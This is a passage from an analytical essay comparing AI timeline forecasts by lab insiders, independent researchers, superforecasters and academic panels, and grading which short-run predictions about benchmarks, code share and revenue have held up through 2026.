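### How Greenblatt doubled his estimate

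Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, outside the labs, but follows them closely. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) revisited arguments that AI might reach eight-hour time horizons by about then, which it had not. Time horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump.

By the spring of 2026 he had raised his probability that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A footnote lists his estimates as 30% for "parity", where a company would lose less by firing everyone in AI R&D than by going back to the AI of 2020, and about 26% for full automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%.

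Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to increase their training compute substantially in 2026. He had also watched agents complete huge software projects whose results were easy to check. With one or two hours of written guidance from him, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two such projects. They wrote tests, ran them, fixed what failed and kept going, so a bad decision seldom ruined the project. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times.

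Greenblatt also found reasons for caution in his experiments. When he asked agents to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thought AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers' taste. That helps explain why his median for parity was still early 2031, although he had nearly doubled his probability for 2028. Ajeya Cotra, another close observer outside the labs, gave early 2030 for a similar milestone.

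Greenblatt gave 26% and Clark gave 60% for nearly the same event by the same date, within a few months of each other. Those are odds of about 0.35 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which differ by a factor of a little over four. Evidence that is four times as likely if AI research is about to be automated as if it isn't would be enough to move Greenblatt to Clark's figure. Clark may have seen such evidence inside Anthropic. But the gap may only mean that he is more optimistic, since Greenblatt described his own numbers as unstable and had moved noticeably towards later dates in the week before he published them.

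### Public results move most forecasts

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts repeated forecasts by well-known researchers and two heads of AI labs of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

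Public evidence explains this pattern better than private knowledge does. Anyone could see that there was no very large jump in 2025 and that the coding agents of early 2026 were unexpectedly good. In mid-January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, seven weeks later, she had concluded from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

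Private knowledge did matter in November. METR's conclusions, which came from Anthropic's internal data, moved Lifland's forecast by about two years or more at once. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. So Anthropic's data revealed something that well-informed outsiders hadn't worked out. But the report moved Kokotajlo's forecast by only a year or so, because he had already given a superhuman AI researcher even odds of arriving before 2029 and had little room to move his date.

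In the April update, some lab researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland respect were predicting automated AI R&D sooner than they did, both in public and in private. As outsiders, the AI Futures Project counted these predictions alone as only slight evidence, partly because many other researchers expected it to take longer. The forecasters would have considered it a good reason to doubt that an automated coder was possible by 2029 if nobody at the labs had thought so, but they learn much less from finding a few believers among thousands of staff.

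Agreement between outsiders and insiders is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because these forecasters talk to one another. Kokotajlo adjusted his doubling time towards Lifland's and Greenblatt's. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Greenblatt's analysis of Anthropic's prediction, and Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article in November. When four such people move their dates earlier in the same month, their changes are not four independent pieces of evidence. Selection and conformity can therefore produce early dates even among people who don't work at a lab. The group that matters may be a circle of people who follow AI closely, some of whom work at labs.

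Commercial incentives explain even less of the variation. Amodei and Hassabis both run labs that need enormous sums, yet their dates were three to nine years apart. By FutureSearch's reckoning, Amodei moved his date later in 2025, which an executive who cared only about attracting investors would have had no reason to do. Incentives could still make every lab leader's date somewhat too early, since a shared bias wouldn't make them disagree.

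All of this evidence comes from people who choose to publish dates. FutureSearch picked researchers who had given at least two precise forecasts, and it notes that most famous people in AI never give precise forecasts or never update them. Anthropic's official prediction doesn't show what most of its employees believe. Former insiders become known for their dates mainly when those dates are striking, whether they warn of takeover within a year or dismiss the technology their old employer sells. The public record may therefore exaggerate how much insiders disagree and make the typical insider's date look too early.

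## Whose forecasts have held up so far

The main dates in dispute, 2028 and 2047, are still in the future. But insiders, panels and independent forecasters also made predictions for 2025 and 2026, and some of those can now be checked. Most of them concern benchmark scores, and only a few concern how much real research AI does, which matters more here.

### Benchmarks that panels underestimated

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and climate change. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

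| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Either better knowledge of AI or a general optimism about technology could explain the experts' smaller error. Experts also expected more of other technologies, which made those forecasts less accurate. For example, they predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all the short-run questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field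 were about equally accurate.

The LEAP panel has made the same kind of error more recently. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but weak explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

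The panel's forecasts of time horizons show more of the reasoning behind such errors. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Reaching 3.4 hours would require horizons to double about every seven months, as they did before 2024, but going from there to eight hours by the end of 2030 would require them to double only about every three years. The typical panelist therefore seems to have expected growth to continue at the old pace for a few months and then slow sharply, though these are medians of separate questions and perhaps no individual expected both.

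Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Its November tests put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week with 50% success. Astra's horizon with 80% success would be roughly eight hours if the ratio between the two is similar to Mythos Preview's. In that case, AI has reached the milestone the experts forecast for 2030 about four years early.

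Published authors made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, the median author expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. OpenAI's agents resolved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Almost everyone else also failed to predict this. Todd, who expects advanced AI early, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such a result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

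The surveyed academics' forecast on one question about research was 28 years too late, which is a good reason to distrust their other late dates. But subtracting 28 years from those dates wouldn't correct them, since it would turn 2047 into 2019, which has already passed.

### The forecasters who got benchmarks about right

Forecasts from the online survey that recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter were more accurate. Its participants, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, made predictions around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

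| Question | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the experts' reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
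| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Participants were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also judged their own uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and between 70% and 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 58% for revenue.

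Staff of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did well. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Jonas Vollmer 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did worst on questions about coding and research. Vollmer expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo expected too much on RE-Bench. Those are the two benchmarks closest to AI R&D, and the errors were in the direction their critics would have guessed.

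The gap between 10th and 41st place is partly due to when the two forecasters answered the survey. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Vollmer came 8th among the 275 who answered later and knew about o3.

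RE-Bench also shows that a correct benchmark forecast can be weak evidence about the automation of real research. METR designed the tests to track the automation of AI R&D, and AI beat the experts' reference score on them in 2025, roughly as participants had expected. Nobody concluded that AI R&D was automated, and Epoch AI points out that the tasks are much tidier than real research.

### Ninety percent of the code

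The best-known insider forecast to come due is about how much real-world code AI writes. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The six months ended in September 2025. Whether the 90% forecast came true depends on whose code he meant and which code counts.

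| What "the code" could mean | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All code that reaches production, at any company | 20–25% | No comparable figure |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About half | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% | Probably higher still |

The first figure comes from The Information, which asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Claude looked at industry surveys and gave Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an F. The other two estimates for the deadline come from Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, and draw partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt judged the forecast by merged code at Anthropic, which is generous to Amodei because the original remark wasn't limited to one company, but still concluded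 that the forecast was probably false.

Amodei didn't concede this. In an interview that autumn with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked again, he said it held for many teams but not uniformly. Greenblatt thought those teams were a minority. He was more troubled by the lack of a clear retraction than by the error, and advised against trusting Amodei's offhand remarks about such figures.

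Amodei's forecast was more wrong about the date than about the direction. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). The company's later figure for merged code is lower, though its records miss some of Claude's lines. AI took 10 months by Cherny's account, or more than 14 by the company's figure, to reach a level that Amodei had expected within six. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to mock it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) found it closer to the truth than expected.

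Greenblatt also tried to quantify the error. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he presumably gave about a 65% chance to success within six months, and so 35% to the actual outcome, which was no success by then. Greenblatt guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", meaning that he would have given the actual outcome somewhat more than twice the probability Amodei did. But Greenblatt hadn't written down a full forecast in advance, so he is scoring one that he might have made.

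Even if Amodei's forecast had come true, it would have been weak evidence for automated research. He said at the time that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and decide on the overall design. Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive.

### OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's 2027 prediction

OpenAI did better by its own account. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, though Jakub Pachocki warned that the company "may be quite wrong" about the dates for its goals. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had one.

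OpenAI set the goal, defined it and graded its own result. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out probably favours work that is easy to check. The definition also allows human help. The published figures don't support the claim on a stricter reading, in which the system must usually finish tasks of a few days without help.

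Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still unresolved. It fails if AI obviously can't do virtually all AI R&D by the start of July 2027. But in an autumn 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt drew up a schedule for the prediction alongside his own expectations, and both can already be compared with events.

| Measure | Schedule leading to powerful AI in March 2027 | Greenblatt's expectation | What has happened |
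|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster AI makes research engineers | 5 times by September 2026 | About 1.75 times by the end of 2026 | About 1.7 to 4 times, depending on the company and method |
| Company engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not | Many months long by September 2026 | Nearly a day long by the end of 2026 | At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October |

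AI is far behind the fast schedule in the length of tasks it can complete, and seems to be behind Greenblatt's expectation too, although Anthropic's agents may do better than OpenAI's. The amount AI speeds up engineers is probably at or above his figure and still below the schedule's.

Benchmarks moved faster than Greenblatt expected. By May, Mythos Preview had already reached the time horizons that his trend implied for the end of 2026. He also expected a smaller acceleration of AI progress than METR found at Anthropic. He was right that the fast schedule was too fast, but his own forecast was too slow in several respects. The prediction is still unsettled, with about seven months left.

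Labs can err on the side of caution in formal documents. Anthropic says in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the speed at which capabilities improve. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

Kokotajlo and his colleagues fall between lab insiders and surveyed academics, since he once worked at OpenAI but none of them works at a lab now. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, makes many dated, numerical predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write it, have graded those for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of change in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July they raised the figure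 to roughly 75%.

Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy around this average. SWE-bench Verified had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario's September 2026 forecast for the largest AI company was $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then, according to Todd's figures.

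*AI 2027*'s most important prediction for automated research is how much AI would speed up AI R&D. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speedup was smaller than the scenario had supposed, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. In November, Mowshowitz read METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. Research may well have sped up in between, but the evidence also changed, from Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimates to a study with access to a company's records. How accurate the forecast looks depends heavily on who measures the speedup.

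### Why four surprises may count as one

A track record's value as evidence depends on how many separate things it tests. The superforecasters gave the four AI results in the 2022 tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, these would multiply to a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. The domain experts' probabilities would multiply to about one in 500, so the evidence would favour their view of AI over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1.

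But the results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. In the extreme case, the least likely result, the Olympiad gold, could occur only if the other three did too. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, so the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio lies somewhere between this one and the one that assumes independence, and four more benchmarks of the same sort would not add much evidence.

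The same applies to a forecaster's good year. The 2025 survey had only eleven questions. One was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how well its models could persuade people, and it was never resolved because the company dropped that category. Three others were also about OpenAI's risk ratings, so the company itself decided the answers.

Time horizons pose a different problem, because the models are becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success for the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is right at that upper mark. With measurements this noisy, her forecast might be a near miss or quite a good one.

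How accurate insiders appear can depend on which predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's unsigned site *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September, it had counted one success among the five that had come due. The failures include Amodei's 90% forecast and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd, who expected fast progress himself, looked at a different set and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Loud predictions are often extreme, so the site's low success rate is a poor measure of insiders in general.

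### From one year to twenty

Even a long and fair record of short-run forecasts might not show whose predictions about the distant future to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored very slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference.

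This makes sense if people disagree more about what benchmarks mean than about how fast scores will rise. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who forecast very different dates for advanced AI, mainly because Erdil considers benchmarks a less reliable guide to it than Lifland does. Both could predict every 2027 score correctly and still disagree just as much about the dates.

Simple rules are also hard to beat over short periods. Individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even their combined median didn't clearly beat it. Extending trends has worked well so far in AI, which somewhat supports insiders who rely on it. But this method can't show when a trend will end, and most people who expect automated research in the 2040s assume that one will.

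Forecasters may also be skilled in one area and not in another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. If laws, investors or a negotiated slowdown determine when a lab can hand over its research to AI, a good record of predicting capabilities will matter less.

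### Do outsiders guess low and insiders guess high?

Panels and published authors have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. This supports the first half of a common summary, that outsiders underestimate benchmark results while insiders overestimate real-world change. But participants in the 2025 survey were also mostly outsiders, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. Expecting fast progress seems to have mattered more for accuracy than working at a lab.

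Outsiders have underestimated some real-world changes as well. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they passed $100 billion in July. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. METR's report on Anthropic then surprised several outsiders who follow AI research closely. But most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

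There is much less evidence that insiders expect progress too soon. It is mainly Amodei's 90% prediction, which came true late, and a few bold remarks by other executives. On the other side, OpenAI says it met one of its goals. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, counting from October 2025, gives a date between March 2028 and early 2033. The later date would be embarrassing for the company but still 14 years before the published authors' date. However, an error seen over six months may not grow in proportion over several years, especially if the hardest parts of research come last.

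The forecasts that have come due so far are mostly predictions by academics and superforecasters about how AI would do on exams, and predictions that chief executives made in interviews. A fair comparison would need insiders and academics to forecast AI's performance on the same real research tasks, such as the share of day-long projects that OpenAI's agents will finish unaided by the end of 2027. LEAP could ask its members from the leading labs and its professors this question and score both groups a year later.
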